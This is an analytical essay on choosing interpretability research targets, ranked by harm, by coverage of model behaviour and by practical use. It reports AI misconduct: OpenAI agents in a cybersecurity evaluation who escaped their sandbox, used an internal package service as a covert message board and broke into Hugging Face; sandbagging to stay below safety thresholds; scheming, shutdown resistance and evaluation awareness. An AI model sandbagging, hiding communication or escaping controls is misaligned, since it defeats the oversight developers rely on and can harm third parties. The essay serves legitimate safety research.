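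Sometimes the law determines which behaviours must be explained first. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes that opaque models are legally barred from uses such as mortgage assessment, where lenders have to be able to explain their decisions. This requirement applies even if the harm to any one applicant is small compared with the harm from a cyberattack.

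### OpenAI's five tests

AI companies also use possible harm to decide which capabilities to watch most closely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version dated 15 April 2025) tracks a capability if the risk it creates passes all five of these tests.

| Test | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | OpenAI can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable severe harm |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm |
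| Severe | A plausible scenario leads to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| Net new | Without frontier AI, existing tools (those of 2021, for example) could not produce the outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that actor |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or cannot avoid it because no feasible remedy exists |

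The three areas that passed were biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, OpenAI set a "High" threshold, at which a model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a "Critical" threshold, at which it creates a new route with no ready precedent. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

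In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (August 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after a model called Astra neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This is close to the April 2025 definition of the threshold.

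The ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon clearly passes the five tests. The causal pathway is that the model helps someone with a basic technical background get past steps that would otherwise have stopped them. OpenAI measures this capability with evaluations that experts designed to cover each stage of the process. The resulting attack could kill thousands of people, which no remedy could undo. To check that the risk is net new, OpenAI compares the model's help with what a novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found adds no new risk.

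Persuasion does not pass all of OpenAI's tests, and OpenAI removed it from the tracked list in this version. OpenAI argues that many of the risks need society-wide solutions. It also prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and investigates influence operations. But it doesn't specify which test persuasion fails. The blog essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* finds only one technical reason for the exclusion, the "instantaneous or irremediable" test, which Meta had proposed first. OpenAI's wording refers to its definition of severe harm, which suggests that persuasion fails the severity test.

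A propaganda campaign might contribute to a war that kills thousands, but only through many later decisions by voters and governments. Each decision gives other people a chance to respond and makes it harder to show that the campaign caused the deaths. These intervening decisions are a good reason to use different safeguards for persuasion, but they don't show that the total harm would be smaller.

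### A second list for regulators

Another OpenAI list, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, does include persuasion. The framework sets out how the company meets California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

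This framework sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework, so the same company gets a different list of risks for the same models. The list includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to over $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore count under this framework, but would fall short of the "thousands" in the Preparedness Framework unless it also gravely injured many more or did enormous economic damage.

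A risk can be on the list before anyone has a good way to measure it. OpenAI has defined tiers of capability for cyber offence and weapons, but it has none for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. Its tiers for loss of control are also exploratory, except those for self-improvement. Measurement is therefore most developed for the help a model could give a malicious person, and least developed for what a model might do against its developer's wishes.

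### Measuring a danger is not explaining it

All these rules are for choosing what to measure and guard against. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the five tests as a way to decide which capabilities the company should prepare for. A high score on a biology evaluation shows that a model can help a novice, but not which mechanism produces the help or how the model learned to give it in training.

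For many decisions, the score is enough. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards however it works internally. OpenAI has even treated models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that they had. So the capability that is most urgent to measure can be a low priority to explain.

The score isn't enough if the model might be distorting it. In what OpenAI calls *sandbagging*, a model responds to an evaluation significantly differently from how it would perform under real conditions. A model that hid its knowledge of biology could stay below the threshold and avoid the safeguards. OpenAI proposes to find a way of testing that overcomes the problem, or to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. The second option again avoids the need for an explanation, but a developer that always assumes the worst will restrict some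 harmless models.

Harmful intentions are harder to measure than knowledge. At OpenAI's top tier for loss of control, monitoring a model and its chain of thought can no longer reliably detect an attempt to escape human control. Amodei says that looking for deception by talking to a model is like asking people whether they are terrorists, which can provide clues but is unreliable. He therefore wants interpretability to work like a medical scan that detects lying and power-seeking from the inside. In 2025, he expected such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests its most capable models.

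Timing is another of his reasons for doing this first. He bet that interpretability would reach this point within 5 to 10 years, but thought that extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both estimates are right, researchers can't count on having time to work through their targets in whatever order is convenient.

### Scheming or confused

Google DeepMind's interpretability team argues for explaining misbehaviour early, using the example of a model that inserts a security flaw into the code that monitors it. The flaw does the same damage whether the model was scheming (deliberately working against its developers while hiding this from them) or just confused about the task, but the right response depends on which it was. If the model was scheming, its developers should raise the alarm and look for the cause throughout its training, but if it was confused, they should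 fix the fault without treating it as a sign of something worse.

A simple calculation shows when the answer is worth having. Let *p* be the probability that the model was scheming, *C* the cost of the full response, and *L* the loss if the model was scheming and its developers only fixed the fault. Assume that the full response would prevent the loss, and that fixing the fault costs almost nothing. Without an explanation, the developers' best choice has an expected cost of min(*C*, *pL*). With a perfectly reliable explanation, they pay *C* only when the model was scheming, so the expected cost is *pC*. The explanation is worth the difference:

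V = min(*C*, *pL*) − *pC*

If *C* is 10 and *L* is 100, the explanation is worth most, 9, when *p* is 0.1 and the two responses look equally good. When *p* is 0.01, it is worth 0.9, because without it the developers would sensibly choose the small fix and would probably be right. When *p* is 0.9, it is worth 1, because they should make the full response anyway. Raising *L* to 1,000 while *p* stays at 0.1 adds nothing to the explanation's value, because the danger already justified the full response.

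The numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out the chance that knowing a problem's cause will help developers fix it. But the example shows why "most harmful first" and "needed for a decision first" are different rules. The second gives priority to cases where people are unsure what to do and an explanation would change what they decide.

Google DeepMind's study of shutdown resistance was a first attempt at this on an easier case, where changing the instructions was enough to test the suspicion. There may be no such test for harder cases. Evidence is easy to collect if a model misbehaves constantly, but if it misbehaves only when there are signs it won't be detected, each incident may look like an ordinary mistake.

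The team thinks the task is manageable because investigators would need to explain only one incident, not prove that a model is safe in every situation. But the team also wants rigorous evidence for anyone who has to justify drastic action, and it admits that interpretability is better at providing qualitative insight than complete or precise accounts. An explanation might therefore be good enough to guide the next round of tests but too weak to persuade a company to withdraw a profitable model. Clearing a model is harder still, because finding no sign of scheming in one incident does not rule it out in others.

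### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, the question arose about a real attack. During one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations, its agents got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. 日本時事新聞's Japanese-language article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that a research model OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible, and that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations.

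OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. According to the company's report of 26 August, which 日本時事新聞 summarises, the agents got around both barriers through an internal service that supplied software packages. They wrote files to it, used it as a message board and reached the internet through it. On 4 July the service became unstable and stopped working, and the next day OpenAI began to treat the problem as a security incident.

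This describes how the agents got out, but the right fix also depends on why they did it. A cybersecurity evaluation asks agents to break into things, so they might have misunderstood where the exercise ended. In that case, clearer limits and stronger barriers could be enough. If training had taught them to pursue a high score by any available route, OpenAI would have to change the training and would want to know where else the agents behave this way. That would be more than confusion, but it would be scheming only if the agents were also working against the company. Agents could have shared messages in any of these cases, so their cooperation doesn't show why they got out.

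The content of the messages could help to settle the question. Messages between agents are probably better evidence than a model's later account, since other agents may have acted on them, but they don't show what happened inside the network.

OpenAI acted before it published its report. By 18 August it had announced stricter monitoring and a two-week pause in some of its training, though it said the breach was not the only reason. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was also using more computing power to study how its systems reason and act. Acting first is sensible in an emergency, because an attack on another company has to be stopped whatever the motive. The motive matters later, when developers decide what to change in training and whether to trust the next model.

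### Dangers that are not on the list

The main objection to ranking by harm is that people can rank only the harms they have thought of, and tend to favour those they can measure. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi complains that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. thezvi argues that a company should track risks long before they become problems, and that waiting until they meet all the criteria may mean acting too late.

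The objection about measurement is largely right. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a lower group, the "Research Categories", which it studies but does not track in the same way, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, are a better reason for the lower rank, because they make the harm less likely, while secrecy only makes it harder to assess. Sandbagging is in the same group, even though a model that sandbagged could invalidate the measurements of every tracked capability.

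Ranking dangers by expected harm also requires knowing how likely each one is, which is hard to estimate before researchers can explain how models work. Amodei complains that the opacity of models makes it hard to find solid evidence for or against deception and power-seeking, which is why some people find the theoretical arguments compelling and others find them laughable. Researchers could rank by the worst case instead, but then any behaviour that someone can connect to a catastrophe would go to the top, however weak the connection.

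Doshi-Velez and Kim want explanations because nobody can list all the ways a complex system might fail. This supports the objection about unimagined dangers, since a fixed list of dangers is incomplete for the same reason. The first version of OpenAI's framework, published in 2023, included a process for identifying unknown kinds of catastrophic risk. The 2025 version has no section on this, although the company promises to review its categories periodically and when it learns something significant.

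An incomplete list can still be useful, as the attack on Hugging Face shows. Fifteen months earlier, OpenAI had warned in its framework that a model with strong cyber skills that could act on its own for long periods might get around sandboxes and monitoring. If that happened, the company could lose its ability to track all the other risks. OpenAI had therefore described the danger in general terms, although it had not mentioned that agents might break out of a cybersecurity test and into another company's systems.

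Researchers who rank by harm also need to reserve some effort for searches that ignore the ranking. For example, the displays of emotion that Google DeepMind found in Gemini's training transcripts would not have been near the top of any list of catastrophic risks, and nobody yet knows whether they belong there.

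## Ranking by how much of the system an explanation would account for

For someone who wants to understand a system as a whole, the best target is the one whose explanation would account for the most of what the system does. That could be a skill the model uses all the time, or a principle that holds across many skills and many models. Ranking by possible harm gives little reason to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two small numbers, but addition might rank much higher here because Lindsey and colleagues found part of the same machinery at work in astronomical tables and journal citations.

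### The ten commonest skills

As language models get larger, their average loss (the error in predicting text) falls smoothly, even though some abilities seem to appear suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes to explain both facts with the hypothesis that a model's knowledge comes in separate units, or "quanta", such as a single fact or the skill of continuing a numbered list. On this hypothesis, a model either has a unit or lacks it. Models learn the most frequently used units first, and larger models also learn less frequently used ones.

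With the skills listed in order of use, the *k*th one helps with a randomly chosen piece of text with probability

pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α sets how quickly use falls off, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over every *k*, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that learning a skill lowers the loss from *b* to *a* on the text where the skill helps. A model with the first *n* skills then has an average loss of about

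L = a + C·n^−α

where C is a constant. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, loss falls with model size at the same rate, so researchers can read α off the curve. Michaud and colleagues measured 0.083 on six models from the open Pythia family. They left out a seventh, the largest, because it did not fit the curve. An earlier study had found a similar value, 0.076.

The value of α makes a huge difference to how much a few explanations could cover. The table applies the formula to three values.

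| α | Ten commonest skills | Hundred commonest | Thousand commonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% of use | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 0.24 | 50% | 71% | 83% |
| 0.083 | 22% | 35% | 46% |

If α were 1, explaining ten skills would leave little to explain. At 0.083, researchers would need to explain about 2,400 skills to cover half of use. To cover 90% they would need more than 600 billion, far more than the number of parameters in any Pythia model, so the formula can't be true that far down the list. But it suggests that the first few explanations each add the most coverage, and that after those, explaining ten times as many skills adds only about ten percentage points. Starting with the most common skills is sensible, but it is unlikely to lead to an understanding of most of the system.

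The middle row comes from an attempt to measure the skills directly. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. They grouped tokens if the same changes to the model's weights would improve its predictions on them. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The sizes of the groups fell off with an exponent of about 1.24. The theory predicts 1.08, but the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two figures are compatible. If 1.24 held all the way up the list, ten skills would cover half of use, compared with about a fifth at 1.08. The researchers measured the exponent only between the 100th and 1,000th largest groups, so nobody knows whether it does.

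"Use" here means use in predicting the training text, which may differ a lot from what people ask a finished model to do. A skill's share of use also differs from its share of the remaining errors. Tokens that the Pythia models predicted almost perfectly were by far the most common, but most of the average loss came from much harder tokens. Explaining the most common skills first would therefore mainly show why a model succeeds on easy text, and would leave rare but dangerous behaviour until last.

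Later researchers have revised parts of the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training. In the original version, the number of parameters and the amount of data separately limit how many skills a model can learn. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a new scaling law in which the two act jointly, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text is available for training.

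### Whether skills are separate units

These calculations assume that there are separate skills to count. Michaud and colleagues built a toy task that does have separate skills. It consists of 500 puzzles, and solving each one means working out whether the number of 1s in three particular positions of a string is odd or even. Some puzzles come up much more often than others. Small networks learned each puzzle suddenly, but they learned different puzzles at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly.

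Real language models are messier, since on most tokens the Pythia models improved at several sizes instead of one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens depend on several skills, but they accept that learning might be gradual. They say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on real text. The researchers trained models with up to 6 billion parameters in more than 110 runs and tracked the loss on individual tokens. The loss on a typical token stayed level, dropped over a short stretch of training and then levelled off. The drop came at about the same point in runs with different random seeds. The drops had similar shapes, and their timing was enough to reconstruct how fast the overall loss fell. When the researchers gave more weight to text with many tokens whose loss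 was due to drop in the next stretch of training, the loss on held-out text fell 11% faster.

This is strong evidence that a smooth curve can hide many localised changes, but weaker evidence that each change is the model learning one skill, because Wang and colleagues fitted a single S-shaped curve to each token's loss. That method finds the main drop even if there are several smaller ones.

Other results also suggest that skills don't simply add up. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) separates the loss into parts that correspond to different directions of change in a model's weights. These parts revealed sudden improvements on particular grammatical constructions whose ordinary loss curves looked smooth. But some changes that helped with one construction made the model slightly worse at a similar-looking one. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024)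 derives the same kind of power law from a theory in which networks learn skills gradually and in parallel, so the power law alone can't show that networks learn skills one by one.

Skills can also depend on one another. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) describes a harder version of the puzzles, in which networks trained on four simple puzzles and a fifth that combined all four. Within two billion examples, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined puzzle. When the simple puzzles were left out, none of the 40 did. Frequency alone would not predict this, since every example in the second group was the combined puzzle.

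Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add this dependence to the theory. They give each skill a priority

ω = p/κ

where *p* is the share of examples that need the skill and κ is how hard the skill is to learn given what the network can already do. For example, a network may need x⁸ on every example and still learn to square numbers first, because squaring three times gives x⁸. In their experiments on puzzles built from simpler puzzles, networks usually learned the simpler ones first. When the researchers made the composite puzzles five times as common, most networks learned those directly. The same task can therefore leave a network with different skills, depending on the mix of examples.

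Even a skill that sounds self-contained may consist mostly of other skills. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained a chess model that never received a training signal for replies to check. It gave almost half its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king were not in check. But among the legal replies, the one it rated most likely was the player's actual move in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a fully trained model and 30% for chance. The model had learned from the rest of its training how to choose a good reply, and lacked only the rule about which replies are legal.

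Explaining how the fully trained model responds to check would therefore mostly mean explaining how it chooses chess moves in general. Researchers who rank by frequency should count indirect use too, and prioritize the parts that many other abilities build on.

The order in which models learn tasks may help identify those parts. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracks 91 simple tasks through the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Copying came first, followed by tasks such as changing words to capitals, and multi-step arithmetic came late. Across 45 pairs of models, the order had an average rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. Agreement was much weaker when the researchers measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed accuracy.

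An early skill isn't necessarily a foundation for later ones. In 22 of 76 comparisons between a composite task and its parts, the model reached the threshold on the composite before at least one of its parts. To show that a later ability depends on an earlier one, researchers have to find the mechanism and remove it.

### Induction heads

Researchers have done this for copying. An *induction head* is an attention head that helps a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Suppose a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat". An attention head in an early layer marks each word with the word before it, so "sat" is marked with "cat". The induction head, in a later layer, finds the word marked with "cat" and makes the model more likely to predict that word, "sat", next. This works even for sequences that never appeared in training, because the model copies the pattern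 from the current text.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Catherine Olsson and colleagues made the much broader claim that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, including in large models. One piece of evidence was that the heads appeared suddenly during training, at the same time as in-context learning improved sharply. If the claim is right, a pair of attention heads explains much of one of the broadest abilities of language models.

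Removing induction heads tests their role better than a correlation does, because two things that happen together may have a common cause. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this experiment on models predicting artificial sequences from patterns earlier in the prompt. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. This confirms that some in-context learning depends heavily on induction heads, although the task involved repeating patterns, which these heads should be good at.

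The broader claim needed revising. In 2025, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, which represent the task that a set of examples demonstrates, such as translating into French. They found that learning a task from a few examples depended mainly on the function vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of those heads had been induction heads earlier in training, so induction heads may matter more to how this ability develops than to how a large finished model uses it.

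*In-Context Algebra* (2025) also shows that copying develops early. Models trained to work out algebraic rules from the prompt first learned to copy facts word for word, then to copy them with the terms swapped. Other mechanisms emerged later and more gradually. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that induction heads take longer to form when the training sequences are longer.

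"In-context learning" turned out to be too broad a target because it covers both repeating a pattern and working out a task from examples. The induction head was still a good mechanism to explain. It occurs in many models, it has a specific function that researchers can test by removing it, and studying it helped them discover that in-context learning involves more than one ability.

### Puzzles that rarely arise in practice

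Other widely studied phenomena have a weaker claim to generality. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) discusses three of them: double descent, grokking and lottery tickets. The papers that introduced these had more than 7,000 citations in total by June 2025. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that all three have little direct relevance to practical work, so explaining each in isolation has little value.

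In *double descent*, a network's error on new data falls, rises, and then falls again as the network gets larger. Textbooks describe only the first fall and the rise, which they attribute to more flexible models memorising their training data. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that double descent is not expected when developers use standard techniques to discourage memorisation, and that it generally doesn't show up in studies of how large language and vision models scale. They also suspect that parameter count is a poor measure of a network's complexity, which would make the curve less mysterious.

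Grokking, or delayed generalisation, occurs mainly on small algorithmic datasets. The delay usually shrinks as the dataset grows, and attempts to find standard grokking in realistic settings have failed. Researchers have produced it with other kinds of data, but only by starting the network with much larger weights than usual. The jump in performance also looks less dramatic when plotted as loss rather than accuracy, as do some jumps in emergent abilities.

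According to the *lottery ticket hypothesis*, a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that could be trained alone to the same accuracy as the full network. Finding that smaller network in advance would reduce the computation needed for training. But the original method requires researchers to train the large network first, remove the unimportant weights and then reset the rest to their starting values. Years of work have not produced a practical shortcut. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the hypothesis, has said he no longer thinks people should work on lottery tickets as a research area.

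Double descent and grokking seem to be rare in practice, but Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that lottery tickets probably exist in networks generally. Nobody can use lottery tickets directly, which matters a lot to an engineer but much less to someone who wants to know how networks work.

Jeffares and van der Schaar invent an explanation to show how little use a narrow one can be. They count how many of a network's parameters are prime numbers after rounding, and show that this count tracks test performance in both double descent and grokking. The pattern is real, but it gives no reason to expect anything about other networks. An explanation can also account for all of a system's behaviour and still be of little use. A list of every calculation inside a network predicts everything the network does, but they consider it a weak explanation because it teaches no general principle.

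They don't want researchers to abandon these phenomena, which take few resources to study and can test broad theories. Double descent led researchers to re-examine the textbook account of memorisation. Grokking encouraged researchers to look for measures that reveal steady progress behind a sudden jump in performance. Work on lottery tickets influenced methods for making networks smaller and cheaper to run.

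Jeffares and van der Schaar therefore recommend that researchers establish exactly when a phenomenon occurs and share code that reproduces it. Researchers should also explain how a theory would be useful outside the original setting, compare it with rival theories there, and report failures as well as successes. They should preregister their predictions by publishing them before running the experiment.

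The strongest objection is that nobody can tell in advance which explanations will turn out to be general. Jeffares and van der Schaar answer that a rough estimate of usefulness is still better than chance, and that researchers and funders routinely make such estimates. That is true, but they also say that much of the practical value of this research came as a by-product, so a strict demand for likely usefulness at the outset might have blocked some of it. Nor do they compare projects that aimed at a broad theory with projects that tried to solve one puzzle thoroughly. Their advice is more convincing as a standard for finished explanations, which researchers can test in new settings, than as a way of choosing which puzzles to study first.

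A behaviour can also be worth explaining even if it is rare in practice. If double descent is missing from large models because developers already discourage memorisation, explaining it helps to show what those precautions do and what might happen if someone dropped them.

### When small models are a good guide

Most of this research used networks far smaller than the ones people use every day. An explanation that holds only for a toy network accounts for very little. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this is a general weakness of the field. Predictions about deep learning typically hold only in closely related settings, whereas the same law of gravity applies both on Earth and to the Moon's orbit.

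Findings seem to carry over most easily between models that differ only in size. Marosi and Antal measured how much a model falls behind on a skill when it receives only part of the training signal for that skill. On ordinary web text, measurements on models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters closely predicted the delay for six skills in models with 7 billion. In chess, measurements on models with up to 431 million parameters gave good predictions for one with 3 billion.

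Moving to a different subject was harder. Marosi and Antal's theory says that if a model receives a fraction *f* of the signal for a skill, its odds of getting an answer right are

odds(*f*) = *f* · odds(1) + (1 − *f*) · odds(0)

for models that have made equal progress on everything else. Here odds(1) belongs to a model that received the whole signal and odds(0) to one that received none. In small chess models, the predicted odds were typically off by about 4%. For five skills involving Othello, chemical formulas, nested brackets and web text, they were off by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.2, and for a sixth, also involving brackets, by a factor of more than 5. The researchers could describe these cases much better with a related formula, but only after fitting some of its numbers to each skill. The general shape of the relationship carried over between subjects, and the exact numbers often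 did not.

Liu and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy as models became less alike. The order in which skills were learned had a correlation of 0.93 between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, an open model. The correlation was 0.64 between the 13-billion version and the smallest Pythia model, which is older and was trained on different data. That is still far better than chance, but many individual skills could be learned in a different order.

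Research on grokking shows that part of a toy result can hold in other settings even when the rest doesn't. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) studies networks that see their training data only once, which is closer to how developers usually train large language models. These networks did not memorise first, but they still gradually built up useful internal features before suddenly mastering the task, so the lesson about hidden progress applies to them too.

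Findings from the toy puzzles also differ in how well they apply to other models. Wang and colleagues found their localised steps in language models trained on real text. The extreme dependence on simpler puzzles may be less typical. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark call their task fairly contrived and note that developers often train specialised systems successfully on narrow data. For example, a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a broad collection of text first.

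A researcher choosing a small model to study can therefore be fairly confident about broad patterns, such as which of two skills comes first, but should be more careful about exact rates and complete circuits. For example, a circuit that fully explained an ability in two smaller models did not fully explain it in the 3-billion-parameter model, which kept some of the ability without its induction heads. The safest approach is to predict the result for the next size up before measuring it, as Marosi and Antal did.

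These studies of how skills develop cover only pre-training, in models with at most 13 billion parameters. Developers put current commercial models through extensive further training, including reinforcement learning, which could change which skills the models use most. A ranking based on pre-training text may therefore not suit the finished model.

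## Ranking by what an explanation would let people do

Researchers who rank targets by practical use ask at the outset what people could do with an explanation. Kantamneni and Tegmark, for example, showed that GPT-J represents small numbers as a helix and uses it to add them, but knowing this is not enough to fix the sums the model gets wrong. Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly adopted the practical approach in December 2025, when it announced that it was no longer trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Other researchers objected that important discoveries rarely look useful in advance.

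### From a distant goal to a task for today

The Google DeepMind team's main aim is for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Nobody can experiment on systems that don't exist yet, so the team works backwards from its aim to something researchers can measure now.

A project begins with a *theory of change*, an account of how the work would help. For example, developers will need to find out how well future models' aims match their own. The researcher then picks a stepping-stone goal, which the team calls a *North Star*. In this example, it could be to stop models from acting differently during tests. The researcher next chooses a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal, such as suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The proxy is good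 if success would make the researcher more confident of reaching the North Star.

A proxy task can be something other than a benchmark, such as the auditing game or predicting which change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people. In one project the team supervised, the North Star was to control what a model learns when its training data contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove. For the proxy task, the researchers put the cue in every training example and tried to stop the model from learning it without changing the data. Several methods failed. The one that worked removed the directions in the model's internal activity that corresponded to the unwanted concept.

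An important problem can still be a poor choice for a particular team. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how his team chooses problems through a series of filters. The team lists everything that might help AGI go well and keeps what is on the critical path. It then narrows these to problems where interpretability researchers have a *comparative advantage*, meaning they can add more than they could elsewhere, and finally to those it can study on current models. For Nanda, these advantages include altering a model's internal activity, investigating at length why a model did something, and finding explanations that nobody expected.

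Evaluation awareness passes the comparative-advantage filter because the usual remedies are weak. Developers can often fix a problem with better data, but realistic test data is hard to produce cheaply when models can recognise text that another model wrote. Steering doesn't depend on making the test look real.

The last rule is to try the simplest method first. Researchers should spend a few days on prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought, and develop something new only if these fail. Reading the chain of thought and changing the instructions were enough to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown. The team used to think that looking inside a model was inherently more rigorous, but now thinks that evidence from either inside or outside the model can mislead.

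Under this procedure, a behaviour can rank highly as a test case for methods even if nobody needs the explanation itself. The team expects most findings about today's models to matter more for showing which methods work than for what they reveal about those models. For example, it values its study of how models recognise familiar names mainly as evidence that sparse autoencoders can turn up unexpected things, and secondarily as an insight into why models make things up.

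### Two weeks of curiosity

The team has a separate approach for curiosity-driven projects. The researcher starts in a "robustly useful setting", which resembles important aspects of future systems and is likely to produce something interesting whichever theory of change turns out to be right. Examples include models that reason at length and real cases of deception or reward hacking.

The researcher can then explore freely for a fixed period, which the team tries to keep to two weeks. Every few days the researcher should stop and ask what the main idea is. When the time is up, the researcher tries, preferably in conversation with someone outside the project, to find a proxy task that would show whether the idea is right. If none turns up, the team recommends extending the period no more than once.

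The final test should not rely on interpretability's own concepts. For example, showing that a steering vector made from prompts about evaluation increases blackmail is stronger evidence than finding a feature whose label suggests evaluation awareness. The project that compared models before and after they learned to reason met this standard. To test whether training had mainly taught the model when to backtrack, its researchers built a hybrid in which the earlier model wrote the text and the reasoning model only determined when to backtrack. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers devised this test after forming the hypothesis, which the team allows. That makes it easier to choose a test the hypothesis will pass, so such results need checking on new cases.

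The team doesn't count toy models, very small language models or models specially trained to misbehave as robustly useful settings, because their quirks may not carry over to the most advanced systems. This rules out open-ended work on many of the small networks that researchers use to study how skills develop. In the comments, one reader argued that specially built models can be better stand-ins for future systems. For example, forcing a model to begin its reply with chosen words often makes it reveal secrets. A more capable model might notice the trick, and researchers could build a model that notices it now. A member of the team agreed that such models are good for testing a specific prediction, but doubted that exploring them freely would lead to useful discoveries. The reader largely accepted this.

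### Why Google DeepMind cut back on sparse autoencoders

The team came to value proxy tasks through its own work. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged by how accurately they rebuilt a model's internal activity from a limited number of active features. The scores improved, but Nanda says he learned little in the first half of the year. A perfect reconstruction would be valuable, but nobody knew how useful a small improvement was.

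The team therefore looked for a task that sparse autoencoders should be good at. In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity, including requests disguised by a jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's refusals). They expected that a probe using only a few meaningful features would ignore accidental cues, and so would work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks than an ordinary linear probe, which uses all of the activity.

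They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, including new jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as requests to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single feature could not fit even the training data. A probe that used about 20 features did well on prompts like those in training but distinctly worse on the new ones.

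Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did significantly worse on the new prompts when the researchers gave it the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activity, so the autoencoder was apparently losing information about harmful intent. But the comparison slightly favoured the linear probe, because before the test the researchers had removed accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as endings in brackets, that the probe might have relied on. The autoencoder's features had helped them find these differences.

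The team acknowledged that one task was not enough to justify a change of direction. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used 113 datasets, on subjects from front-page headlines to logical entailment. They tested whether adding probes based on sparse autoencoders would help someone who already had five standard methods. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and then measured its performance on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, the new probes did best in validation on 14 datasets, and adding them slightly lowered average test performance. They also gave no average benefit when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. They often did worse than a standard probe when the test prompts differed from the training prompts, for example in language.

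*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes researchers being misled several times by promising results that disappeared once they found a stronger method to compare against. Other groups had similar experiences. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2024 attempt by Farrell and colleagues to make a model forget knowledge useful for biological weapons by fixing the related features at chosen values, which worked less well than other methods. Researchers who tried to steer models with sparse autoencoders also found that simpler methods did better.

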